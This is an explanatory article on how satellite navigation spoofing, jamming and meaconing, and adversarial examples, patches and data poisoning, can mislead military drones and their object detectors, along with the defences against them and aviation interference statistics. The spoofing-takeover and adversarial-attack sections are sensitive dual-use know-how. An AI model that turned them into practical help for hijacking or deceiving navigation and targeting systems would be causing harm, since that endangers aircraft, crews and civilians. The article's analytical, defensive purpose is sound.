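# Adversarial manipulation of satellites, GPS and autonomous military systems

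## How do military machines find their way and recognise objects?

Adversarial manipulation means deliberately giving a machine false input so that it reaches a wrong result, such as a drone computing the wrong position or a camera system labelling a tank as a truck. Military machines are vulnerable to it mainly in how they navigate and how they recognise objects. Most navigate with the help of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS or the Chinese BeiDou. A growing number also use neural networks to recognise objects in camera images. Both the radio signals and the images come from outside the machine, often from places that an opponent controls.

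The war in Ukraine has made this laboratory concern a daily one. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use against Russian targets. LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (August 2026) repeats the figure.

### One drone from catapult to target

The Hornet is a small fixed-wing strike drone that the American company Perennial Autonomy builds and Ukraine flies against Russian supply routes. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance, according to a single defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The manufacturer discloses little about the design, and *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) relies on media reports and Russian analyses of wreckage.

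The Hornet drone can navigate using a satellite receiver, inertial sensors that measure its own motion, and a downward-facing camera. A processor compares the camera's view of the ground with stored maps, according to Forces News' *Hornet drones hunt targets*. An opponent can interfere with the satellite receiver by radio, either by jamming (drowning the signal in noise so that the receiver loses it) or by spoofing (sending counterfeit signals so that the receiver computes a false position or time). Shumlianskyi suspects that the receiver is only a secondary aid on this drone, perhaps included to reveal such interference. Navigating by camera requires no radio signal, but it does depend on a correct map and on ground that still looks like the map.

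Near the target, the drone relies mainly on an object detector, a neural network that marks and labels objects in an image and gives each a confidence score. The operator sees each object's type on screen and chooses one. The drone locks on from about 300 to 500 metres away, and the flight controller, the computer that moves the control surfaces, steers the dive without needing the radio link. False input can now come from the scene itself, through a decoy or a painted vehicle, or from errors that someone planted in the detector months earlier.

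It is hard to establish how much the operator decides. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that a human makes the final decision on target and engagement. But Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026) both relay the ministry's June 2026 account of other mid-range drones, in which the onboard AI takes control at a designated map square and places the lock-on marker automatically. Both statements can be true if the operator approves the square or can veto the marker. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Perennial Autonomy declined to explain the Hornet's piloting system to journalists. The operator's role matters for deception because a person watching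 the video may notice a decoy that the network accepts, but nobody is watching after the link drops.

Drones also miss without enemy interference. Shumlianskyi mentions Hornets whose automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. On video, such a glitch looks much like a successful deception.

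The Hornet's mix of sensors is fairly typical. Uncrewed Systems Technology reports that the American Black Widow drone uses camera navigation alongside GPS and inertial sensors. According to Mezha, Ukrainian intelligence found a single GPS module in Russia's V2U and concluded that the drone probably navigates by camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition and guidance often come as add-on modules that fit many kinds of drone. A flaw in one such module could therefore affect many types of aircraft.

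### Position from travel times

According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Global Positioning System Overview*, each GPS satellite, about 20,200 kilometres up, broadcasts its own code and a message describing its orbit and clock behaviour. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until it lines up with the received signal. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, about 67 milliseconds from a satellite directly overhead, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives a distance.

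The satellites carry atomic clocks. The receiver has a cheap quartz one, whose error *t* spoils every distance by the same amount. For a satellite at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance is therefore

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·t

and there are four unknowns: the receiver's coordinates x, y and z, and its clock error t. Four unknowns call for four equations, hence at least four satellites, as Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* explains. The receiver solves them together, typically once a second or more often, and gets the exact time along with the position.

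Light travels 299.8 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond produces a range error of about 300 metres. If all the signals arrive a microsecond late, the equations absorb the delay into t, which makes the clock wrong but leaves the position correct. If only one arrives late, the computed position shifts. Once counterfeit signals have replaced the real ones in the receiver, a spoofer can therefore make it compute a false position by setting the signals' relative delays, without sending a false coordinate.

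Attackers can forge the open civil GPS signal because the US government publishes its specification so that anyone can build a receiver, and anyone who can reproduce the signal's code can also transmit it. Nothing in the traditional civil signal proves where it came from. Todd Humphreys called it "the most popular unauthenticated protocol in the world", as quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Expert, lawmakers at odds over GPS security* (2012). The genuine signal is also weak after travelling 20,000 kilometres, according to ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, so a nearby transmitter easily overpowers it. Galileo is the exception among open signals. Since July 2025, its navigation message has carried authentication that any user can check free of charge, according to EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message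 Authentication (OSNMA)*.

GPS satellites have encrypted the precise code in their military signals since January 1994. An attacker without the key cannot predict the code, and so cannot simply generate a fake signal. The attacker can still jam receivers with noise, or record the real signal and rebroadcast it after a delay, though steering a receiver to a chosen place that way is much harder. The newer M-code is stronger and harder to imitate, but the RNT Foundation's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026) rejects the claim that it makes receivers jam- and spoof-proof.

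M-code is also scarce. Breaking Defense's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026) reports that US forces may need up to a million receivers and that the responsible Army office had fielded nearly 4,000 by July 2026, two decades after the first M-code-capable satellite was launched. The large Gray Eagle is the only Army uncrewed aircraft that will get M-code, because small drones lack the space and power. All 31 satellites send encrypted signals alongside civil ones, but *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), warned that full M-code had not reached operational use because its new ground control system was late. The Pentagon cancelled that system in April 2026, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026).

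### Position from motion

Inertial navigation works out position from acceleration and rotation, which accelerometers and gyroscopes measure. Software adds up acceleration over time to get speed, and speed to get distance. The system needs no outside signals, so it is immune to radio interference, but its errors also add up, making the calculated position less accurate over time.

A rough calculation shows how fast inertial navigation drifts. VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, a manufacturer's guide, gives typical errors for industrial-grade sensors of one thousandth of gravity for the accelerometer and ten degrees per hour for the gyroscope. The accelerometer error alone produces a position error that grows with the square of time, to about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The gyroscope error slowly tilts the software's estimate of which way is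 down, so the software counts part of gravity as forward motion. Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* states that the resulting position error grows with the cube of time. For the VectorNav figure, that is about 17 metres after one minute and 17 kilometres after ten. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) analysed a small system that was off by more than 150 metres on average after 60 seconds. Adding magnetic sensors cut that to about 5 metres.

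Cheap drones therefore need regular correction from satellites or a camera. This makes them vulnerable again to the deception that inertial navigation seemed to prevent, because a false fix that the software accepts becomes the starting point for the next stretch of dead reckoning.

### How a detector learns, and what its score means

To train an object detector, people first draw boxes around the tanks, trucks and launchers in a large set of images and label each box. The detector is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn pixel values into guesses about boxes and labels. For each batch of images, the training software computes a loss, a number that measures how far the guesses are from the human labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network does well on images like those it trained on. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform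 offers developers 5 million labelled battlefield frames for this purpose. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that the platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video streams, at 2.2 seconds per item. A detection rate does not measure how often a system marks something harmless.

In a common design, the network computes a raw score s for each box and each kind of object, then converts it to a confidence score between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 5 becomes 0.993. The software drops every box whose confidence score is below some threshold, so an attacker can hide a vehicle by pushing its score below the threshold. A score of 0.99 means "right 99 times in 100" only for images like the training data, if at all, and an attacker will look for images that differ from it.

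### Small changes that add up

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) the label that a model gives it. An adversarial example is an altered image x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

although d is small, say no more than ε in any pixel, and the object in the picture is still what it was. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

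Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a very simple model why a small d can be enough. Take a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Now raise each pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. Every change pushes the sum the same way, and the score moves by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels, each changed by 0.01, and weights averaging 0.1 in size:

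0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is hard to see. But if the change to each pixel is chosen to push the raw score in the same direction, the changes can add up to a shift of 10. That can take the score from −5 to +5, and the confidence from under 1% to over 99%. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its pushes mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.1, the typical shift from noise is about 0.1, a hundredth as much. Ordinary tests with noisy images will therefore not reveal the danger.

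In software tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues altered the images with a larger ε of 0.25, which left the digits readable. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Researchers disagree about whether the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that these networks also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that networks were unusually non-linear in exactly the directions that adversarial changes take. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on why adversarial changes work. The arithmetic shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it may not fully explain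 why real detectors fail.

### What each attack needs access to

Working out how to alter an image is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the model's inner workings and can compute the effect of each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for an online service but a large one for an enemy drone, which may be armed each time the attacker tests an input on it. A transfer attack is more plausible. The attacker builds a substitute model, finds an input that fools it, and hopes the same input fools the real one. Captured wreckage could help if the model's files survive in readable form.

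Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack changes the image file, while a physical attack changes the scene the camera records. One physical method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed by an optimisation program to mislead the model. The patch may be plainly visible, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Data poisoning happens earlier still, when someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

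| Attack | What it changes | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Reception of the radio signal | A transmitter within range |
| Spoofing | The apparent source and timing of the signal | A transmitter within range; for encrypted signals, also the key or a live recording |
| Physical attack | The scene | The object or ground that the camera will record |
| Digital attack | The image file | The data path between camera and model |
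| Data poisoning | What the model learns | The training data, perhaps months before the flight |
| Computer intrusion | Software, stored maps or commands | A way into the computers, through a network, an account or a supplier |

The attacks in the top three rows require no contact with the machine. They also suit contested territory, where armies most want to send drones and where, as Alhajjar (2022) observes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the other side has the most control over the environment. A digital attack on a drone in flight would usually require a computer intrusion first, and an intruder with that access could often change the target directly. High success rates on image files are therefore weak evidence of what a painted truck can achieve.

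Real attackers do not always use optimisation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred the images.

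## How does a false GPS signal take over a receiver, and how can it be caught?

To displace a genuine satellite signal, a counterfeit has to reach the receiver with slightly more power. This is easy because the genuine signal is very weak after travelling 20,000 kilometres. A GPS satellite transmits its civil signal with about 25 watts, according to the FCC's *GPS L1 Link Budget*. The satellite's antenna concentrates that power on the Earth, making it equivalent to 479 watts sent equally in all directions, according to Penn State's *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams*. About 10⁻¹⁶ watts reach the receiver.

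Radio power falls with the square of the distance. A transmitter 20 kilometres from the receiver is about 1,000 times nearer than the satellite, so each watt it radiates arrives 1,000² times, or a million times, stronger. If we round the satellite up to 500 watts, a one-watt transmitter on the ground arrives

1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000

times as strong as the satellite.

This assumes a clear line of sight and a receiving antenna that is equally sensitive towards the satellite and the transmitter. A one-watt transmitter is powerful enough to match the satellite's signal from almost 900 kilometres away, but the curve of the Earth blocks it long before that. Over flat ground, the line of sight between a ground-level transmitter and a drone 100 metres up ends at about 36 kilometres, and hills shorten the range further. Satellite antennas on aircraft also face the sky. If such an antenna is 100 times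 less sensitive towards the ground, the factor of 2,000 drops to 20.

The receiver's processing also helps, but only against noise. The civil GPS code is a pattern of 1,023 steps that repeats every millisecond. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by an aligned copy of the code and adds up the results. The genuine signal's 1,023 contributions all have the same sign, while those from noise mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only by a factor of √1,023, or about 32. This raises the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about 32 in amplitude, or 1,000 in power. Noise from a jammer that starts out 2,000 times as powerful as the signal is only twice as powerful after one millisecond of adding, and receivers can add for longer than that. A counterfeit signal carries the right code and gains as much as the genuine one, so spoofing takes far less power than jamming.

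### Displacing the true signal

Once a receiver has found a satellite, it follows the signal with a tracking loop. The loop compares the signal with slightly early and slightly late copies of the satellite's code, and keeps adjusting its timing so that both match equally well. This keeps it centred on the peak, the timing at which the match is best, regardless of who transmitted the signal.

In a gradual takeover, the false signal starts out weak and aligned with the genuine one, so their peaks coincide. The spoofer raises the power until the false peak is higher, then slowly shifts its timing, and the receiver's tracking loop follows. The receiver never loses the signal, but its computed position drifts away from the true one. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a spoofer of this kind that they built at the University of Texas. It had to match the genuine signals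 to within a few metres at the target's antenna, so its operators needed to know where that antenna was, which is much harder with a fast-moving target.

An abrupt takeover doesn't need this precision. Noise or a much stronger signal breaks the tracking loop's lock on the genuine signal, and the receiver searches again and locks onto the strongest match. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental case at a 2017 navigation conference in Portland, where a signal simulator leaked and many smartphones within about 10 metres locked onto its signal and showed the wrong date or time. Abrupt takeovers leave clues, such as a jump in power, position or clock time. In *Jammertest* (2026), the organisers of Norway's annual interference trials call spoofing coherent if the false signals continue the genuine ones almost seamlessly, and incoherent if the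 receiver suddenly picks up a different set of satellites. They consider the incoherent kind easier to detect.

An attacker can also rebroadcast genuine signals, a technique called meaconing. An antenna picks up the satellites' signals in one place, and a transmitter sends them out again in another. This delays every signal by the same amount. The receiver treats the common delay as clock error, so it computes the position of the pick-up antenna instead of its own. FFI's *Jamming*, from Norway's defence research establishment, explains that all receivers in the area then report the same false position. Meaconing also works on encrypted signals, because the attacker doesn't need to decrypt them to rebroadcast them.

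Takeovers are often incomplete. Argo and colleagues classify them by which measurements go into the position calculation:

- If the receiver uses only genuine measurements, the deception has failed, although the interference may still blur the position.
- If it mixes genuine and counterfeit ones, the outcome is hard to predict. It may compute a shifted position, a completely false one, or none at all.
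- If it uses only counterfeits, it computes a false position that is consistent and under the spoofer's control.

Smartphone tests reviewed in the same survey show that a receiver that withstands one attack may fail against a slightly different one. One team found three Android phones fairly resistant. The phones tracked the forged signals but often did not use them to calculate their position, probably because they still received genuine signals on a second frequency and could also locate themselves by mobile and Wi-Fi networks. The team then tested 18 phones, jamming them first and placing the false position 12 kilometres away instead of 144. These phones were much more likely to report the false position.

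### From false position to false course

An autopilot compares the computed position with the position where the drone should be, and flies to close the gap. In its simplest form:

commanded velocity = k × (target position − computed position)

where k sets how strongly it corrects. Suppose that a drone is hovering on target and a spoofer shifts its computed position 10 metres to the east. If k is 0.5 per second, the drone flies west at 5 metres per second.

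With genuine signals, the computed position would shift as the drone flew west, and the correction would fade out. But when all the counterfeits come from a single transmitter, the drone's movement changes their delays by the same amount, so the receiver again computes a change in its clock error instead of its position. The computed position stays 10 metres too far east, and the drone keeps flying west. To stop it, the spoofer has to track the drone's true position and keep adjusting the false one. That is why Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash but difficult to control one finely.

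The team tested the attack outdoors on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a civilian rotorcraft about 1.5 metres long and unrelated to the Hornet strike drone. It hovered on autopilot 18 metres above the ground and 620 metres from the transmitter. The counterfeit signals took over its receiver immediately. When the team shifted the position the receiver computed, the drone flew in the opposite direction. A safety pilot was on hand to keep it from drifting out of control.

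In the last three demonstrations, the team forced the drone downwards, even though the Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. Its navigation software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, so a false climb was enough to make the autopilot descend.

Accounts differ on how typical the drone was. Shepard and colleagues describe it as in its stock configuration. But Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the team switched off the manufacturer's mode for flying without GPS, because they wanted a drone that relied on GPS, and that the test took place in "ideal conditions". The experiment showed that a spoofer can hijack a hovering civilian drone at short range if the drone has no fallback. It did not test a military receiver, or a target whose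 position the attacker did not already know.

UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) reported that the team planned to repeat the demonstration on a moving drone 10 kilometres away. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the drone's own estimates of its position and velocity. The earlier paper had counted the receiver alone as captured if either the false signals have moved so far from the genuine ones that the two no longer interact, or the false signals are so much stronger that the genuine ones no longer matter.

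By this definition, a spoofer can capture a drone without being able to control its flight. Kerns and colleagues analysed and simulated how a spoofer could lead a captured drone far off its route without raising an alarm. Their field test achieved only rudimentary control, and the navigation errors made the rotorcraft crash. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* later studied the same problem in commercial DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber, starting from the premise that it was still difficult to steer a drone with false GPS signals alone without crashing it.

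### The drone that Iran captured in 2011

This difficulty is relevant to the best-known claim of military spoofing. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot, and had then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan.

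Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claim highly questionable because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. They mention a conjecture that Iran might have succeeded by jamming those signals and spoofing the civil ones, if the drone was programmed to fall back on them. The US Air Force denied Iran's account and said it knew why the drone had crashed, but declined to give the cause, SecurityWeek reported. The White Sands test makes the spoofing step more plausible, since it showed that false civil signals can divert a drone that depends on them. It is not publicly known whether the RQ-170 ever depended on civil signals, and Iran's claim remains unproven.

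### Checks inside the receiver

A defence can detect that some signals are false, identify which ones, or restore the true position. Each of these is harder than the one before. Detection alone is still useful, because a drone with another way of navigating can then stop using GPS.

The simplest check is to monitor signal power. Genuine satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so the total input hardly changes as satellites come and go. When a stronger signal arrives, the receiver automatically turns down its amplifier, which software can detect. Software can also monitor each satellite's signal-to-noise ratio. Android phones provide both readings to apps, but Argo and colleagues caution that the amplifier readings behave differently across devices.

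Power checks catch jamming and crude spoofing but usually miss a counterfeit only slightly stronger than the genuine signal. They still make an attacker's work harder. Shepard and colleagues point out that a spoofer who has to keep the power low cannot drown out the genuine signals, so these continue to distort the shape of the peak that the receiver tracks. A receiver can look for this distortion, but reflections from the ground and buildings produce similar distortions, especially when the receiver is moving, so the check tends to cause false alarms or has to be made less sensitive.

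Other checks test whether the measurements agree. A receiver needs four satellites to solve for its position and clock error. With eight, it has four extra measurements, and if no position fits all eight distances, at least one of them is wrong. This catches many partial takeovers, but it misses a full set of counterfeit signals computed for one false position, because those agree with each other. The receiver can also check whether the distance to each satellite changes at the rate implied by the signal's Doppler shift, whether the drift of its own clock suddenly changes, and whether another frequency or satellite system gives the same position. These checks need little more than software and, for the last one, a suitable receiver. Each fails if the spoofer also gets that quantity right, so they mainly help by increasing the number of things an attacker has to fake at once.

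A check against inertial sensors is harder to evade, because a radio signal cannot alter what an accelerometer measures. The navigation software predicts the drone's next position from its measured motion and compares the prediction with the next satellite fix. If the expected error is 5 metres and the fix is 200 metres from the predicted position, the software can reject it.

A false position that drifts slowly is much harder to catch because the inertial prediction drifts too. If the false position moves away more slowly than the prediction does, it can stay within the prediction's uncertainty. False fixes can also corrupt the inertial system, a problem that *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes in crewed aircraft, where that system is meant to be the backup. Better sensors drift less, but they are expensive. Having inertial sensors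 is also not enough to prevent capture. The Texas team captured the Hornet Mini even though it combined its GPS receiver with inertial sensors, an altimeter and a magnetometer.

For this reason, Shepard and colleagues recommended testing the whole navigation system. They proposed that civil drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms) in non-recreational use should face four standard attacks in a laboratory, and pass only if each attack had no effect or was detected.

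### Antennas that sense direction

Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while counterfeits usually come from a single transmitter. Two antennas side by side can reveal the difference. If they are a distance d apart and a signal arrives at an angle θ from the vertical, tilted along the line between them, it travels an extra

d × sin θ

to reach the farther antenna. The wavelength of the main civil GPS signal is 19 centimetres. With the antennas half a wavelength apart, a signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same time, while one from the horizon reaches the second half a wave later. If eight supposed satellites all show the same offset, they are almost certainly one transmitter.

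An array of antennas can block a false signal as well as detect it. The receiver delays and combines the outputs of the array's elements to cancel whatever arrives from a chosen direction. This suppresses both jamming and spoofing, and can let the genuine signals through again. But an array can generally cancel only one fewer direction than it has elements, so several spoofers in different places are harder to deal with than one. It also loses any genuine satellite that lies in the same direction as the attacker's transmitter. Arrays add cost, weight and size. Phones do not have them, and a small expendable drone has little room for one.

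*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* tries to get some of this information from a single ordinary antenna. The method turns the antenna to three fixed orientations and records each satellite's signal strength in each one. The strength of a genuine signal should change in a way that depends on the satellite's position in the sky, and spoofed signals from one source break that pattern. The method needs no special hardware, but the antenna stood still in each orientation, which a drone in flight can't easily do.

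### Signals that prove their origin

Authentication adds something to the signal that a spoofer cannot forge. In Galileo's OSNMA, the satellite sends its navigation message with a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, then reveals the key a little later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag and check the message, and it checks the key itself against a public key it obtained in advance. The delay prevents a spoofer from learning the key in time to forge a tag.

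OSNMA authenticates the message but not the time at which each signal arrives, and a receiver calculates its position mainly from those arrival times. An attacker who relays genuine messages with altered timing may still shift the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming, though it reduces the impact of spoofing by exposing unauthenticated data.

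OSNMA is also the authentication service with the widest civilian use so far. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU that needs a smart tachograph has had to carry one with OSNMA. The tachograph records driving times. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positions on new patrol vessels, and the chipmaker Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices such as wearables. A receiver needs additional software to use OSNMA. Galileo's operator also plans to authenticate GPS navigation messages through Galileo.

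A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to close the timing gap. It encrypts the code that receivers use to measure distance, so a spoofer can't generate it. Civilian receivers should not hold the secret key either. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), the receiver instead downloads pieces of the code over the internet in advance, encrypted with keys that OSNMA will only reveal later. In the meantime it records the incoming signal. When the key arrives, the receiver decrypts the code and looks for it in the recording. This gives it an authenticated distance, but slightly late and only if it has already downloaded the files. Rebroadcasting remains possible in principle, although a receiver with a good clock may detect the added delay.

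On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it for the first time outside controlled conditions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. The service is not yet operational, and validation and accreditation are due in 2027.

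The American military encrypts its GPS codes for the same purpose. A receiver with the key can immediately reject any signal that lacks the right code, without an internet connection. But the keys must stay secret, which restricts who can have a receiver and makes a captured one a security concern. Encryption also protects only platforms that have the equipment.

The Army and Navy are already installing receivers for the newer M-code in ground vehicles, ships and Army aircraft, but the aviation receiver programmes keep running into development and integration problems. These findings come from an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *GAO finds Pentagon GPS backup efforts fragmented* (2026). Some aircraft and ground vehicles may have to wait for them until the 2040s or later. The headline of SatNews'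 *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) puts full deployment at 2049 and beyond.

GAO also expects some bombs and missiles to get M-code before the aircraft, ships and vehicles that launch them. A weapon usually receives its initial position from its launcher, so a mismatch between the two could cause problems before and after launch. If the launcher's receiver is easier to spoof, a secure receiver in the weapon does not fully protect it from spoofing.

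### Stronger signals from low orbit

Navigation satellites in low Earth orbit are much closer to Earth than GPS satellites, so their signals can arrive much stronger. Signals from Xona's Pulsar-0 satellite are around 100 times stronger than standard GPS signals, according to Hackaday's *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*.

At the receiver, the signal from the one-watt transmitter 20 kilometres away is 20 times as strong as a low-orbit satellite's signal, compared with 2,000 times for GPS. Because power falls with the square of distance, an interfering transmitter has to be ten times closer to have the same effect, and it can cover only a hundredth of the area. This helps against a jammer behind the front line, but a nearby transmitter still overpowers the signal. A spoofer could also imitate a low-orbit signal unless the operator authenticates it, because a signal's strength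 doesn't prove its origin. The Cipher Brief's *GPS Denied*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that constellations that simply bring GPS-like satellites closer to Earth share many of GPS's vulnerabilities.

Satellites in low orbit also cross the sky within minutes and each cover only a small part of the Earth, so continuous service takes many of them. Europe's Celeste programme had two demonstration satellites in orbit by September 2026. The US Army and Space Development Agency are fielding navigation satellites in low orbit as well, according to The Vanguard USA.

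### Testing receivers on a Norwegian island

Most countries forbid transmitting on satellite navigation frequencies, so manufacturers rarely get to test a receiver against realistic attacks outdoors. They can do so at Jammertest, where Norwegian authorities spend a week each September jamming and spoofing satellite navigation around the village of Bleik on the Arctic island of Andøya. Mountains there shield the mainland from these signals. The 2026 edition, on 14–18 September, included hundreds of attacks, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*.

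*Jammertest*, written by the event's organisers, describes four test areas. The main one is for high-power jamming, rebroadcasting and the most precise spoofing. The second has small jammers, some of them on drones, and transmissions from several directions, which are harder for antenna arrays to handle than a single source. In the third, vehicles drive in convoy with interference inside or outside the group. The fourth is the local airport, where aeroplanes, helicopters and fixed-wing drones fly landing approaches under jamming. Participants know the schedule in advance and get an official log afterwards, so they can match every error in their data to a particular transmission. They can come back the next year to test whether a fix works.

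A 2024 test showed how slowly a takeover can proceed. Over about 40 minutes, a team from the Norwegian Metrology Service gradually strengthened a false signal, and the test site's reported position on a map display moved into the Norwegian Sea, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026). The helicopter's false track mentioned in the headline came from the same year's event, not from this test. The team also tracked the growing time error in nanoseconds by comparing a clock that took its time from the spoofed signals with a reference clock, which a fibre-optic cable linked to a receiver outside the test area.

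The 2026 event also included trials of several of the newer defences. ESA and the European Commission's research centre obtained the Norwegian SAS position fix there. ESA also tested new antennas, and preliminary results indicate that receivers picked up the Celeste signals even under interference. Picking up a signal is much easier than navigating by it, and ESA was still analysing the data after the event.

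Jammertest's organisers want "survived Jammertest" to become a selling point. But Tomas Levin, who heads the event, says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* that the goal is for every receiver to be "knocked out at some point during the campaign". A claim of survival is therefore informative only if the manufacturer says which attacks the product faced. The event's website has a library of public results, but the organisers do not collect information about participants' vulnerabilities and rely on them to publish their own findings.

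## How common is satellite navigation interference, and what harm has it done?

Airliners lost the GPS signal about twice as often in 2025 as in 2021. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects automatically recorded data from more than 300 operators. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights for 2021, 30.9 for 2022, 39.9 for 2023, 56.1 for 2024 and 57.1 for 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as late data come in.

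This series is a better guide to the trend than pilots' reports because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. But it counts losses of signal, which solar storms can also cause. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in the data, so the series probably misses flights on which the receiver kept reporting a position, but a false one.

### What the other figures count

IATA has a second database, for incidents that airlines report. According to IATA (2026), airlines reported 67% more jamming events and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023. These percentages compare the number of reports, not rates per flight, although secondary accounts disagree about what they measure. The automatically recorded loss rate rose by 43% over the same two years. Some of the gap may come from crews learning to recognise and report interference.

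The spoofing figure is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quotes IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, as saying that spoofing incidents rose by 500% between 2023 and 2024. That would make the 2024 total six times the 2023 total, while the newer figure puts 2025 at only 2.9 times the 2023 level. Either reported spoofing roughly halved in 2025, or IATA calculated the two figures from different data. The loss rate doesn't show which, because it doesn't isolate spoofing.

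Other counts differ even more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put the average at 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* (2026). India has required its airlines to report all interference since November 2023, and GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* gives a total of 1,951 cases in two years, fewer than three a day. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report by six European states to the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, that counted almost 123,000 affected flights. Without the period it covers and the total number of flights, that figure is a poor guide to how likely a flight is to meet interference.

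| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 57.1 per 1,000 flights in 2025 | Losses of the GPS signal | Automatic aircraft data, IATA |
| Up 67% and 193% from 2023 to 2025 | Reported jamming and spoofing events | Airline reports, IATA |
| 900 a day | Spoofing reports worldwide | FAA, via FlightSafety |
| 1,951 in two years | All reported interference | Mandatory airline reports in India, via GPS World |
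| Almost 123,000 | Affected flights | Six European states, via UT Radionavigation Lab |

None of these figures is a count of transmitters. A single jammer running all day can affect hundreds of flights, and the same flight can lose the signal several times.

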